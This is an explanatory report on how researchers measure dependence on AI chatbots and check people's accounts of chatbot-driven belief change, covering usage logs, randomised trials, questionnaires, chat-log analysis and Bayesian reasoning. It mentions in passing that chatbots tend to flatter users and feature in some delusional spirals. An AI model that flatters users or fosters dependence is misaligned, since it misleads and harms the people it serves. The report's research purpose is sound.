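Some people in delusional spirals also grow attached to the chatbot. Others who blame a chatbot for harm say only that they could not stop using it, not that it gave them false beliefs. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit post by someone who began chatting with bots for fun and within about a year was staying up with them until the early morning before work. The writer had stopped trying to meet people and had given up writing fan fiction. After putting it off for a long time, the writer removed the chatbots from every device, left the online forums about them and cancelled the subscription.

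The post contains several claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Part of dependence | What only the person can report | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Almost nothing | Usage records |
| Failed attempts to cut down | Whether they meant to stop | Deleted apps, cancelled subscriptions, later returns |
| Distress without AI | How it feels | What they do during an outage or a trial without AI |
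| Displaced activities or relationships | How much they miss them | Friends' recollections, old calendars, comparison with people who stop using AI |
| Lost skill | How confident they feel without AI | Tests without AI, early and late |

Heavy use alone does not make someone dependent in this sense. A translator who works with a chatbot for six hours a day but forgets about it on holiday is not dependent, whereas a student who uses one for 40 minutes a day may well be if she neglects her friends for it and has failed four times to stop.

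### Hours of use

People are poor at estimating how much they use digital media. *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of studies that both asked people about their use and recorded it. Across 66 comparisons, with about 52,000 participants in total, the correlation between self-reported and logged use was 0.38, so people's answers accounted for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in logged use. Heavy users do tend to report more use than light users, but a researcher who relies on self-reports to tell them apart will misclassify many of them.

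The errors had no clear direction. In 49 comparisons of average use, people reported too much in 23 and too little in 23, and only the other three averages came within 5% of the logs. When Parry and colleagues pooled the results, people overestimated their use by 21%, but the plausible range ran from a 6% underestimate to a 54% overestimate. Researchers who have only a person's own estimate therefore can't correct it by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

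Nearly all of these comparisons concerned phones or social media, and none concerned chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, compared users' reports with ChatGPT logs. It randomly assigned 625 regular users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations, but the logs showed no clear difference between the groups.

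Two weeks without AI may have led people to see themselves as lighter users, much as students who took an ineffective study-skills course believed they had improved. But the survey and the logs aren't fully comparable, because the follow-up survey had 442 respondents, only 326 people shared their logs, and the logs covered only ChatGPT. The estimates from the logs were also imprecise, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

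Logs can mislead too, because somebody has to decide what counts as use. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab estimated time spent on ChatGPT from the gaps between messages. They counted a gap of up to a minute in full and replaced any longer gap with 15 seconds. Suppose a man sends a message every three minutes for an hour and spends the time in between reading and thinking about the replies. He would say he had used ChatGPT for an hour, but this method would record 20 × 15 seconds, or five minutes. The researchers acknowledged that their method tended to underestimate use.

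### OpenAI's records and its users' answers

That study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used records that outside researchers rarely see. Software searched more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user asking for comfort or ChatGPT calling someone "honey". The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They also received 4,076 responses to a short survey.

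People's survey answers about feeling close to ChatGPT were consistent with their conversation records. Among the roughly 400 people whose answers the researchers could match to conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in a larger share of their conversations than those who did not.

The survey and the records agreed less about how power users differed from everyone else. In the survey, power users were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend or to say that losing it would upset them. In the records, some emotional cues, including pet names from ChatGPT, were more than twice as common among power users. Both groups rated their agreement on a five-point scale, but power users may have a different idea of what counts as a friend. The survey also appeared only on ChatGPT's website and included only people willing to answer, so its respondents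 may not represent either group.

Some of the questions were hard to answer accurately. One asked whether using ChatGPT had increased or decreased people's desire to interact with others. Someone who dislikes company could answer "decreased" to express that dislike rather than to report a change. Another asked whether they would be upset to lose access for a while, and most people could only guess.

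The same team ran a randomised trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the study. The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes.

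People who spent longer with ChatGPT scored higher on questionnaires about emotional dependence and problematic use, and reported less contact with other people. Here too the records and the answers agreed, but this doesn't show that longer use caused the dependence, because participants chose how long to talk. Those with less social contact at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether changes in the whole sample came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the holidays.

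Time spent with ChatGPT also only partly predicted emotional dependence. People in the text group spent the least time with it, yet they scored higher on emotional dependence than people in the voice groups who used it for equally long. Few participants in any group seemed badly affected. After the first week, the average emotional dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### What people think they use AI for

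People can also misjudge what they rely on AI to do. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI to interview 1,250 professionals. Roughly two-thirds described their use of AI mainly as collaboration, while Anthropic's usage data showed a nearly even split between collaborating with Claude and handing it whole tasks.

This comparison can't show that any of the professionals was wrong, though they may prefer to see themselves as collaborators. The interviewees were not the people whose conversations Anthropic had analysed, and some may have mainly used other chatbots. Someone who asks for a complete draft and then rewrites it herself would also appear in the log to have handed the job over. Anthropic's usage figures also changed within months. Handing over tasks had become more common than collaboration by August 2025, but collaboration was more common again by November.

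A better test compares what people report with their own records. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 people how they used AI for personal questions and then had software label 140,834 messages from their chat histories. Four of the eight labels covered requests for the AI to supply a judgement, a decision or the words to send to someone, and the other four covered requests for help in working these out.

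Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent kind of request. Random guessing would have produced about six or seven correct answers, so people knew a little about their habits. Asking the AI to make a decision was the most common request in the data, but people ranked it third. They ranked asking for help weighing up a question second, but it was second to last in the data.

These errors mostly made people look more independent than they were. When one of a person's three most common requests was for a judgement or decision, the person ranked it low or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for requests for help with their own thinking.

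Part of the mismatch could come from participants understanding the categories differently from how the software applied them. Cheng and colleagues point out that 92% of participants agreed that the report on their messages was accurate. This is weak evidence that the reports were accurate, since Swedish participants in the choice blindness experiments also accepted altered survey answers as their own. But the report included examples from each person's messages, and many people found it surprising. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

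Afterwards, 23 of the 52 participants said they were using AI more than they would like. Logs couldn't have shown this, because they don't record how much someone wants to use AI.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

People who say they can't do their job without AI are estimating how well they would do without it. A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how wrong such an estimate can be. In 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on tasks from their own open-source projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards the programmers estimated that AI had reduced their working time by 20%, but the trial found that AI had increased their working time by 19%, as the software developer Simon Willison reports.

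These programmers had recently done similar work both with and without AI, so they were better able to judge its effect than most people who describe what AI does for them. They still got the direction of the effect wrong. AI may have made the work seem faster by making it easier.

The measured slowdown is out of date. The first trial used tools available between February and June 2025, and METR (2026) began a new experiment that August with more programmers and newer tools. The raw results pointed to a speed-up of 18% among programmers who returned from the first trial and 4% among new recruits, but both figures were very uncertain. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* reports that by early 2026 METR thought it likely that AI was helping programmers more than it had a year earlier. Programmers who say today that AI saves them time may therefore be right,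 but the first trial is still good evidence that people can believe they are saving time when they aren't.

METR considers the new results unreliable mainly because more programmers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI. This probably made the measured speed-up too small. Even in the first trial, one participant held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as he explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. Refusing to work without AI may be a sign of dependence, or a sensible choice if the tool saves a lot of time.

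### Dependence questionnaires

Researchers usually measure dependence by asking people how much they agree with a series of statements and adding up the answers. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) describes several such questionnaires, some adapted from older ones about social media or smartphone addiction. A newer one, the LLM-D12, separates practical reliance on AI from turning to it for comfort or companionship.

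The trial by Fang and colleagues used two questionnaires. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale covers preoccupation with ChatGPT, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control and use of ChatGPT to change one's mood. The other came from a scale of emotional dependence on people, which covers feelings such as an intense longing for a partner. People can long for an absent partner in ways that have no obvious equivalent with a chatbot, so evidence that the original scale works for couples does not necessarily apply to chatbot users.

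*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a questionnaire about how people rely on AI when solving problems. Its developers found four patterns of use in 800 responses, then looked for the same patterns in two further sets of 730 and 1,173. The items were also fairly consistent with one another, scoring 0.84 on a measure whose maximum is 1. Researchers often begin validating a questionnaire with checks like these, which show that it measures something consistently. They don't show that people report their reliance accurately, because someone who exaggerates every answer would also be consistent.

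Researchers may also check whether a new questionnaire agrees with an existing one, but the two may contain nearly the same questions. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) combined several dependence questionnaires for a study of young adults and had to remove overlapping items.

Comparing scores with behaviour is a stricter test. Parry and colleagues found 40 comparisons between logged use and questionnaires about problematic use of phones and other media, and the average correlation was 0.25. The questionnaires can still be useful because they are meant to detect loss of control rather than count hours, but their scores are a poor guide to how long people spend on their phones. For AI, *Beyond AI Literacy* reports that people with higher scores on the Generative AI Dependency Scale performed worse on tasks and in critical thinking. Dependence may have weakened their abilities,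 or people who found the tasks difficult may have already relied on AI more.

A small Korean study shows how the choice of participants can distort comparisons between reported dependence and frequency of use. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited students and workers who used AI often and depended on it, according to the practical items of the LLM-D12. On these items, which are scored from 6 to 36, the four participants who used AI more than 20 times a day averaged 21.5, while the three who used it 15 times or fewer averaged 27. This difference doesn't show that heavier users are less dependent, because the researchers selected people for both frequent use and high scores, so someone who used AI less often may have needed a higher score to be included.

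### When the same person reports both use and harm

Many studies ask the same people how much they use AI and how they are doing, and then correlate the answers. The two sets of answers can go together even if use and harm do not, because some people choose high numbers for everything. Suppose that real use and real harm are unrelated, but this habit accounts for a quarter of the variation in each set of answers. Then:

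correlation between the answers = √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25

The survey would show a modest link between AI use and harm where none existed. Mood can also create a false link, because an unhappy person may both overestimate her hours with a chatbot and take a bleak view of her friendships. A co-author of the review by Parry and colleagues writes in Flux that people in psychological distress seem to be even worse than others at estimating their use of technology.

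Asking people twice helps only partly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people and lower well-being. The second survey can help establish which change came first, but someone who describes their life gloomily one year may do so again the next. The study corrected statistically for the 743 people who did not return, because those who stay in such a study may differ from those who leave.

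A better solution is to take at least one of the two measurements from a source other than people's own answers. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the time spent with ChatGPT came from records, so a habit of choosing high numbers could not have produced the link between time and dependence. Loneliness or a stressful month could still have produced it, by making people both talk to ChatGPT more and feel more dependent on it.

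### Taking AI away

The most direct way to test dependence is to take the AI away. Oh and colleagues asked ten participants to work without AI for four days. They wrote at least five diary entries a day, recording when they wanted to use AI and how they felt, and then gave interviews.

Participants were often frustrated without AI. Some put tasks off until the study ended or accepted lower-quality work, and others found it awkward to ask people for help. But people can miss something useful without being dependent on it. One participant compared working without AI to living without a dishwasher, which is inconvenient but does not suggest addiction.

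Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI. By their own account, AI had been helping them more than they realised, whereas METR's programmers thought it had saved them time when it had not. The Korean researchers did not measure how long the same tasks took with AI, so the evidence that their participants misjudged its help is weaker.

All ten participants in Oh and colleagues' study said that AI had kept them from developing or acquiring skills. One called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Another had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and thought she couldn't. These accounts may describe different problems, since the first participant might have lost an ability that the second had never learned. The researchers did not test anyone's skills. To measure a loss, they would have needed an earlier test of the same person, and to attribute it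 to AI, they would have needed to compare the decline with that of similar people who had not used AI.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues tested whether AI had taken the place of other people. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Participants who went without AI for 14 days reported less loneliness than those who stopped for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also reported seeing more people in person. The loss of a chatbot companion does not explain these differences, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

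When asked how their social lives had changed, people in the 14-day group described an improvement in about 42% of responses and little or no change in another 42%. Those who reported little or no change may have been right, but before the trial most users could not easily have noticed ChatGPT replacing conversations with other people. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has no reason to think about the conversation she might otherwise have had with her mother.

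These results also depend on what people said about themselves. Participants who had given up AI for two weeks may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. The comparison group gave it up for a day, which probably reduced this problem but did not remove it.

People do not always report the social effects that a comparison finds, and they may also report effects when it finds none. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. On average, the companion had no effect on loneliness or relationships compared with the games. But participants who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their social interactions. It may have affected these participants but not the group as a whole, or they may have credited it with changes that would have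 happened anyway.

Asking people to give up AI can also test whether they are able to stop. Of the participants who completed the final survey after being asked to avoid AI for 14 days, 19% broke the rules at least once, even though following them would have earned an $80 bonus. Those participants were not necessarily all dependent, since some may have needed AI for work and, unlike the Reddit user, they may not have had their own reasons for wanting to give it up.

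The people who would struggle most without AI may never enter such a trial. Zhao and colleagues accepted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week. In the Korean study, the participant who had never coded without ChatGPT said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week.

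## How can a researcher check a past change that nobody measured at the time?

Researchers can test how much someone depends on an AI system by taking it away, but they can't rerun the months in which that person's beliefs changed. Usually nobody recorded the earlier beliefs either. If Ruth never answered a survey about basic income, for example, a researcher has to check her account against whatever she and the people around her wrote, kept or noticed at the time.

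### What old records can show

Ruth's account includes claims about her earlier belief, her present belief, the change, its cause and its route. The researcher can ask her about her present belief, but needs older evidence to check the other four claims.

| Evidence | What it can test | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | What the chatbot wrote, when her stated view changed, and part of the route | It leaves out whatever happened elsewhere |
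| Dated messages and posts | Earlier belief and change | People adapt what they write to their readers |
| Diary | Earlier belief, change, and what she thought at the time was causing it | People write on unusual days and may add entries later |
| Purchases, donations and other acts | The latest date by which she had changed | People act for reasons other than belief |
| Medical and work records | Rival causes and their dates | Notes may only repeat what the person said |
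| Relatives and friends | Earlier belief and visible changes | They may have heard her story since |

This evidence can test Ruth's claim about the cause only indirectly, for example by showing that she already supported basic income before her first conversation.

An old message is often the best substitute for a survey. If Ruth texted her brother in April that basic income would pay people to stay at home, she probably opposed it then, though she may have been exaggerating to annoy him. The text can't show whether she was at 2 or 4 on her nine-point scale. The researcher could ask several people who don't know her story to place the text on the scale. If their guesses run from 1 to 4, the text supports her claim that she opposed basic income, but not her exact figure of 3.

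A diary is usually not written for someone else to read, but the researcher should check that the person wrote the entries at the time. A donation to a basic income campaign is harder to dismiss than a statement of support because it costs money, though the person may have given because a colleague asked.

Ruth's work records would seldom mention her opinions, but they would show when she lost her job. People often remember such dates well. In *Concordance of self-reported and medical chart information on cancer diagnosis and treatment*, breast cancer patients' reports agreed with their charts 93.5% of the time for the month and year of diagnosis and 86.4% of the time for the date of surgery. Losing a job may be less memorable than cancer, so the records are still worth checking.

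Relatives can be good witnesses to what they saw. Researchers who study suicide interview someone who knew the dead person well, and *Adversity Over the Life Course* cites a series of studies in which diagnoses based on such interviews agreed with medical charts. Ruth's brother could describe what she argued at dinner, but he can't know what she thought as she read a chatbot's reply. The researcher should interview him separately and ask what he noticed before Ruth told him about the chatbot.

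### Reading a log for influence

A researcher can find support for almost any story in a long log, so they should decide what to look for before opening it. The table shows what the researcher might find in Ruth's log.

| Date | What the log contains | Coders' rating of her view | How sure she sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Ruth raises basic income and calls it unaffordable | 3 | Very |
| 9 June, start | She objects that people would stop working | 3 | Very |
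| 9 June, end | The chatbot has described trials in which few people did, and she says she hadn't thought of that | 5 | Not very |
| 24 June | She returns to the subject and calls the idea promising | 6 | Fairly |
| 10 July | She mentions that she has lost her job | No rating | No rating |
| 20 August | She calls herself a supporter | 7 | Very |

The researcher first looks for the earliest message in which Ruth expresses the new belief. She sent it on 24 June, about two weeks before she lost her job. The job loss therefore can't have started the change, although it may have strengthened it, and she may already have been worrying about redundancy.

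It also matters who introduced what. Ruth brought up the topic and the objection, the chatbot supplied the evidence about work, and Ruth drew the conclusion. A single label such as "introduced by the chatbot" would leave out Ruth's contributions.

Tracing her confidence can reveal changes that her position alone would not. By the end of the conversation on 9 June she had moved to the middle of the scale and become much less sure. She then became more favourable between conversations. She may have been thinking over what the chatbot wrote, or her brother may have persuaded her. A change during a conversation is better evidence of the chatbot's influence. But people sometimes agree just to end an argument, so the researcher should check whether the new view lasts.

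The coders who rate the messages should not know Ruth's account. If they know she credits the chatbot, they may mistake a polite "I hadn't thought of that" for a conversion. They may also expect her support to rise steadily. The researcher can prevent this by giving the coders messages in a random order, each with the few messages that came before it, and by mixing in logs from people who report no change.

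Software can help with long logs, but it has trouble telling role-play from sincere statements. Moore and colleagues revised their automated coding many times to address this in their study of delusional spirals, and they still recommend checking such results by hand. Ruth's messages could be misread in the same way even if she wrote no fiction. If she asked for arguments against basic income on 3 June to prepare for a debate, her message is poor evidence of what she believed.

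### What is missing from a log

Ruth may have deleted the chat in which she changed her mind. The researcher can look for long gaps between dates, or for messages that refer to a conversation the log doesn't contain. Ruth may also have used a second account or another company's chatbot. If she already favours basic income at the start of the log, she may have supported it all along, or the conversation that persuaded her may be missing.

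Even a complete log covers only one source of influence. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), 212 people in India donated their ChatGPT logs, Google searches, and YouTube search and viewing histories. The study was about privacy, but the same combination of records could help with Ruth's case. If her YouTube history showed that she watched six videos about basic income between 9 and 24 June, the researcher would have a rival explanation for the change in that period. Her arguments with her brother would still leave no record unless they had them in writing.

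### How people donate their chats

Researchers usually get logs through data donation, in which people download their own records and choose to share them. The 300 ChatGPT users in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) requested their histories under the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them. They uploaded the histories to the researchers' website and then filled in a survey. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used a larger donated set of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

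People who donate their chat histories may differ from those who don't. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants, or about 27%, completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. *Bowling with ChatGPT* included only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which would exclude someone who used a chatbot for a single evening and changed their mind. SPIRALS, a Stanford-led research project on chatbot harm, asks on its website for people who have had a harmful experience, so it misses users who had similar conversations without being harmed.

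People who donate their conversations risk being identified. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), software on the donor's own device removed names and contact details before anything reached the researchers. It could not reliably remove descriptions of workplaces, life events and other people, which can identify someone when combined, so the researchers decided not to publish the conversations. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a company collected the logs, so the researchers never saw donors' direct identifiers.

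Checking an account makes privacy harder to protect, because the researcher has to know which log belongs to which interview. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donors and their histories. This protected the donors, but it also meant they could not have their data deleted later, as stated in the consent form. A researcher checking Ruth's account could store a coded link separately from her name, which would also let her withdraw. But if the software deleted every date and mention of her employer from the log, nobody could compare it with her work records.

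*From Retrieval to Synthesis* also draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. Ruth told the chatbot about her brother in private, and he never agreed to appear in a study. She cannot consent for him, so the researcher should keep as little information about him as possible. The researcher should also state plainly in the consent form that they will compare her log with her interview. In the study with 767 donors, the researchers wrote in a later form only that they might connect people's answers to "prior research records", which many people would not take to mean their chats.

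### Why the account should come first

Rereading a log can change what a person remembers. Police forces have a similar problem with body-worn cameras, because officers can watch the footage before they write their reports.

Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, tested how watching footage of an event affects a witness's statement. They gave 97 students virtual reality headsets and chest-mounted cameras, and showed them a theft in a bar. A week later, half of the students wrote an initial statement. Half of each group then watched their own camera's footage, while the others watched an unrelated video. Everyone then wrote a statement or revised the one they had written.

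Students who had watched their footage gave fuller and more accurate statements. But when students revised their initial statements after watching, they removed errors and also true details that they had seen but their cameras had not recorded. Anderson et al. (2025) say the resulting reports summarise the footage instead of adding to it.

This would be a serious problem for Ruth, because her chat log records only her conversations with the chatbot. Her brother's arguments and the job loss are mostly missing from it. If people treat logs as the students treated footage, someone who reconstructs her story from the log will tend to leave out the rival causes and make the chatbot seem more important. Adams and colleagues also cite evidence that viewers give more causal weight to what a camera shows. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with chat logs, so this is a prediction.

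The researcher should therefore record Ruth's account before she rereads anything, then let her read the log and make a second statement. American police forces have been moving towards a similar procedure. The US Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident* reports that the share of surveyed agencies letting officers watch footage before making a statement about a serious incident fell from about 92% to 56% in ten years. The Police Executive Research Forum, which ran the survey, now recommends interviewing officers first, then letting them watch the footage and add clarifications.

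The Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents police chiefs, still recommends letting officers watch the video before giving a statement. Supporters point out that stress impairs memory and that a mismatch between a statement and a video can make an honest officer look like a liar. The researcher can use the log without losing the original account by keeping both statements and marking what changed. If Ruth says the chatbot brought up basic income and the log shows that she did, she has made an ordinary mistake.

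Many people have already reread their chat logs by the time a researcher meets them. A plaintiff may have gone through hers with a lawyer, and a member of a support group may have searched for the worst passages to show the others. The researcher can ask people when they last read the log, what they were looking for, and whether they asked a chatbot to explain it. Old emails or posts may contain an earlier version of their account.

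### Asking open questions first

When an interviewer suggests a cause, people can find reasons for it, as they did for altered survey answers. BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative impact assessment protocol* describes a way to avoid suggesting one, which researchers at the University of Bath created to evaluate aid projects without a comparison group. Interviewers ask people what has changed in their lives over a set period and what they think caused it, without mentioning the project. Where possible, neither the interviewers nor the people they interview know which project is being studied. A typical study has 24 interviews and four group discussions.

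The charity Tearfund used this approach in Uganda to study a church and community project that had no real baseline. Without being prompted, over half of the people interviewed credited the project with a positive change. An unprompted answer is better evidence than agreement with a leading question, but it can still be mistaken. The method can't measure how large an effect was, and its designers don't say it can.

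A researcher could invite Ruth to a study of how people's opinions change and ask what, if anything, she sees differently from a year ago. If she mentions basic income, the researcher would ask what led to the change, and only later mention AI and ask for her log. *Managing relationships in qualitative impact evaluation* describes a similar procedure in Ethiopia and Malawi, where researchers revealed the project in stages after the first interviews and used people's responses as a further check. The researchers should tell Ruth at the start that they may ask for other records, and explain the study's full purpose at the end.

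If Ruth comes forward through a support group for chatbot users, she will know what the study is about, but the interviewer doesn't have to know which side she was on or what her log contains.

Once Ruth has answered in her own words, the interviewer can ask about other possible causes. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) asked people whether their view had shifted and what had influenced them, such as "the conversation, new information, or something else". This wording allows for other causes, but it lists the conversation first. In a longer interview, everyone could go through the same list of causes, including family, work, money, news and health, in a random order. For each one, the interviewer would ask what happened and when, because a date is easier to check than an estimate of how much each cause mattered.

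### Building a timeline

An event history calendar can help with those dates. *Event history calendars and question list surveys* describes the first direct experimental comparison of the calendar with an ordinary list of questions. In 1998, interviewers phoned 616 people and asked each about events in 1996 and 1997, using one of the two methods, chosen at random. The researchers compared the answers about 1996 with what the same people had said in 1997.

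The calendar produced better reports of house moves, income and weeks of unemployment, but it also led people to report too many jobs and new household members. A calendar may therefore encourage people to fill empty spaces with events that happened at another time or not at all.

Other evidence for calendars is more modest. In *Use of a self-completed life history calendar*, Yu, Jantchou and colleagues (2026) sent calendars to people in Quebec before a health survey. The 48% of respondents who filled one in left 22% fewer questions unanswered, after adjusting for differences between the groups, but their answers about their parents' ages agreed with birth records only slightly more often. People who filled in the calendar and never looked at it again also left fewer questions unanswered. Filling it in may have refreshed their memories, or more careful people may have been more likely to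 do it.

Interviewers can also use public and personal landmarks. In *A qualitative exploration of the use of calendar landmarking instruments*, interviewers helped cancer patients date their first symptoms with a list that included Christmas, the football World Cup and the patients' birthdays. An interviewer could ask Ruth whether she was already defending basic income on her birthday in late June. If she remembers an argument at her party, the guests may remember it too.

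A second interview some weeks later can test whether Ruth's account stays the same. A different interviewer who hasn't read the first interview should ask again about particular events and dates, rather than have her retell the whole story. If she dates her job loss to July in the first interview and May in the second, the researcher knows to check the date. An account that doesn't change could still be wrong. There is less direct evidence for repeat interviews than for calendars, and each retelling gives her more practice at telling the story.

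### What research with former extremists adds

Researchers who study former extremists face almost the same problem. Nobody measured their subjects' beliefs before they joined an extremist group, and most of the subjects now condemn what they once believed.

For *Narratives of Childhood Adversity and Adolescent Misconduct as Precursors to Violent Extremism*, Simi, Sporer and Bubolz (2016) interviewed 44 former members of violent white supremacist groups in the United States, for four to five hours on average. They asked people to start with their earliest memories and move forward. They saved specific questions about risk factors, such as childhood abuse, for a structured section at the end to avoid suggesting an explanation.

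Few of the 44 interviewees had embraced white supremacist ideology before they got involved. One man, David, said he was homeless when the leader of an extremist group befriended him and offered him shelter. He joined, and accepted the group's ideology only later. If the interviewers had begun by asking which ideas attracted people to the movement, they might have heard much more about ideas and less about shelter. Similarly, someone may first turn to a chatbot because she is lonely and adopt its views afterwards.

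Simi and colleagues acknowledge that memory can distort such interviews. In their study, 43% of the former extremists reported physical abuse in childhood, compared with 28.3% of American adults in a survey. The figures for sexual abuse were much closer, at 23% and 20.7%. The survey respondents were also recalling their childhoods, which makes the comparison fairer, but only the former extremists had spent years explaining how they became extremists.

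Some of the events described in these accounts should have left records. David said that his mother set the house on fire when he was 11, with children inside, and that his uncle phoned the police. A police file could confirm the fire, and the uncle could describe it. Neither could show that David would have stayed out of the movement if he had grown up in a safer home.

Researchers vary widely in how much evidence they gather beyond interviews. Harris, Simi and Ligon (2016), in *Reporting Practices of Journal Articles that Include Interviews with Extremists*, reviewed 48 articles and combined those that used the same interviews, which left 41 entries. Researchers had gathered almost no other evidence in 16 entries (39%) and a lot in 18 (44%), for example by interviewing relatives or analysing a group's documents.

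Harris and colleagues rated whether researchers had gathered other evidence, not whether it agreed with the interviews, so these figures can't show how truthful former extremists are. Some of that evidence also couldn't test a personal story. For example, a group's leaflets can show what it taught but not whether a particular member read them. Likewise, research showing that chatbots tend to flatter people doesn't confirm that a chatbot flattered Ruth.

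The reviewers also found it hard to tell which results came from interviews and which came from other sources. A study of AI and belief could avoid this problem by reporting, for each important claim, who made it, what record the researcher looked for, and whether that record supported the claim, contradicted it or could not be found. Reporting the contradictions is especially useful because readers otherwise cannot tell how often the accounts failed this check.

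Researchers can also combine life history interviews with biographical timelines, as Gould (2021) did in *Hate Exhaustion, Emotional Support, and Desistance From White Supremacist Groups*. A timeline makes it easier to notice when someone gives a cause that came after its supposed effect.

A small number of speakers can strongly influence what people know about a subject. Life After Hate, an organisation that helps people leave hate groups, warns journalists that some former extremists are keener on interviews than others and urges reporters to verify what they hear. C-REX, an extremism research centre at the University of Oslo, found that demand for interviews was high but few former extremists were willing to give them. It planned a shared archive of recorded interviews so that researchers would need fewer new ones. A similar archive for people who say AI harmed them could spare them from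 retelling painful stories, and would preserve early versions before repeated telling made them more polished.

### Combining the account with the log

Once the researcher has several pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule shows how much each should change the conclusion. It says that:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the researcher considers the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

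Suppose the researcher starts with even odds, or 1 to 1, on the claim that Ruth would not have become a supporter without the chatbot. Suppose also that 60% of people in her position would credit the chatbot if it had caused the change, and 30% would credit it if something else had. Her account is then twice as likely if the claim is true, so it moves the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

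Coders who don't know her account then find that she dropped her objection about work during a conversation with the chatbot and began to favour basic income before she lost her job. Suppose the chance of finding this is 50% if the chatbot caused the change and 10% if it did not, which gives a ratio of 5. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, then:

1 × 2 × 5 = 10

The odds are now 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. These numbers are all illustrative, because nobody has measured how often people in cases like hers credit a chatbot correctly or incorrectly.

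Independence here means that, whether or not the chatbot caused the change, the log finding doesn't make Ruth any more or less likely to give her account. Multiplying the ratios is a mistake if she read the log first and built her account from it, because she might then give the same account whether or not the chatbot had changed her mind. Once the researcher knew what was in the log, her account would have a ratio of 1, and the odds would be only 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. If she had relied only partly on the log, her account might have a ratio of 1.2, which would make the odds 6 to 1.

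Taking Ruth's account first reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. She remembers the conversation on 9 June, which the log also records. Because it was memorable, she might credit it with a change that her brother caused. A text message to a friend, or her brother's own recollection, may therefore add more evidence than another passage from the log that she already remembers.

Searching until something fits also weakens a finding, so the researcher should choose the test before opening the log. Suppose the researcher looks for ten different signs of influence, each with a 50% chance of appearing if the chatbot caused the change and a 10% chance if it did not. If the signs are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 99.9% in the first case and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in the second. Finding at least one of the ten is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the chatbot caused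 the change, whereas finding a single sign chosen in advance is 5 times as likely.

The evidence must also be able to count against the account. Suppose a friend finds a message from May, before Ruth had used the chatbot, in which she praises basic income. If such a message is ten times as likely when the chatbot did not cause the change as when it did, it brings odds of 10 to 1 in favor of her account back to even.

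## How should a study be designed before the change happens?

Anyone could have asked Ruth for her opinion in the spring, but a researcher who wants to know it now has to reconstruct it from messages and diaries. A study that begins before people start using an AI system can ask them directly. It can also collect evidence that no archive contains, such as the opinions of similar people who never use the system.

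| Design | What it adds to a person's account | What it still cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Measured baseline | Actual change, without errors of memory | What caused the change |
| Repeated surveys of the same people | When the change happened, and how much answers vary by chance | Whether something else at that time caused it |
| Comparison group | How far similar people moved without the AI | Whether the two groups would otherwise have moved alike |
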